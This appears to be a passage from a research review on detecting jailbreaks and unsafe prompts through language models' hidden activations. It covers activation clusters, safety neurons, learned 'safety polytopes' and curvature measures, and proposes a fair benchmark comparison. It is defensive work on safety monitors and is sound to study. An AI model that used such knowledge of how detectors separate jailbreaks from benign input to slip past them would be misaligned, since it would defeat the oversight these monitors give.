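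Hidden values also reveal jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) compared benign prompts, openly malicious ones and nine kinds of jailbreak in several small language models. Benign prompts formed compact clusters, and jailbreaks generally lay farther from them than openly malicious prompts did. An anomaly detector might therefore need only the benign cluster. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) also found differences between jailbreaks and benign prompts in the internal representations of several model families.

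Single neurons can also carry such information. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) compared 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts and found neurons in the middle and late layers whose activation values differed between the two. The method interprets these values by linking them to words in the model's vocabulary, without reducing them to on/off bits.

Some detectors use polytopes unrelated to the network's own linear regions. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a detector that learns a "safety polytope" in the space of hidden vectors. Each face is a hyperplane trained to separate safe from unsafe examples, so a polytope with one face is an ordinary linear classifier. The detector classifies a vector as unsafe if it lies outside any face.

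A follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), suggests that very few faces are necessary. Its method first passes the hidden vectors through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector with a small number of active features. Two faces then worked best for 12 of 14 categories of harm on Qwen3.5-9B and for 10 of 14 on Qwen2-1.5B. The boundaries between safe and unsafe text are therefore close to linear in these features, and a more complicated partition would add little.

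Other detectors with similar names don't use linear regions either. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) measures the curvature and local dimension of the prompt's representations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the largest and average ReLU outputs in each channel of a convolutional network, but on transformers it uses the largest attention weight instead.

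### The missing comparison

There appears to be no independent replication of the toxicity results from 2025 or 2026. Activation patterns also appear to be untested as an anomaly detector in language models with true ReLU units, such as Meta's OPT family. The backdoor detectors for language models in the earlier section use hidden values or changes in loss, not regions.

A fair test of the seven features would train several linear classifiers on the same labeled texts. One would use the region features and another the average hidden values of the same layers. A third would use 224 random combinations of those hidden values, to match the number of features. Word counts and text length would serve as simpler baselines. Each source would need to include both toxic and clean texts, and the final test would use sources not used in training.

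A test of anomaly detection would train each method only on clean text, then check whether it flags toxic text without also flagging clean text from a new source. Avoiding those false alarms would probably be harder than catching toxic text, because the features succeeded at recognizing sources.
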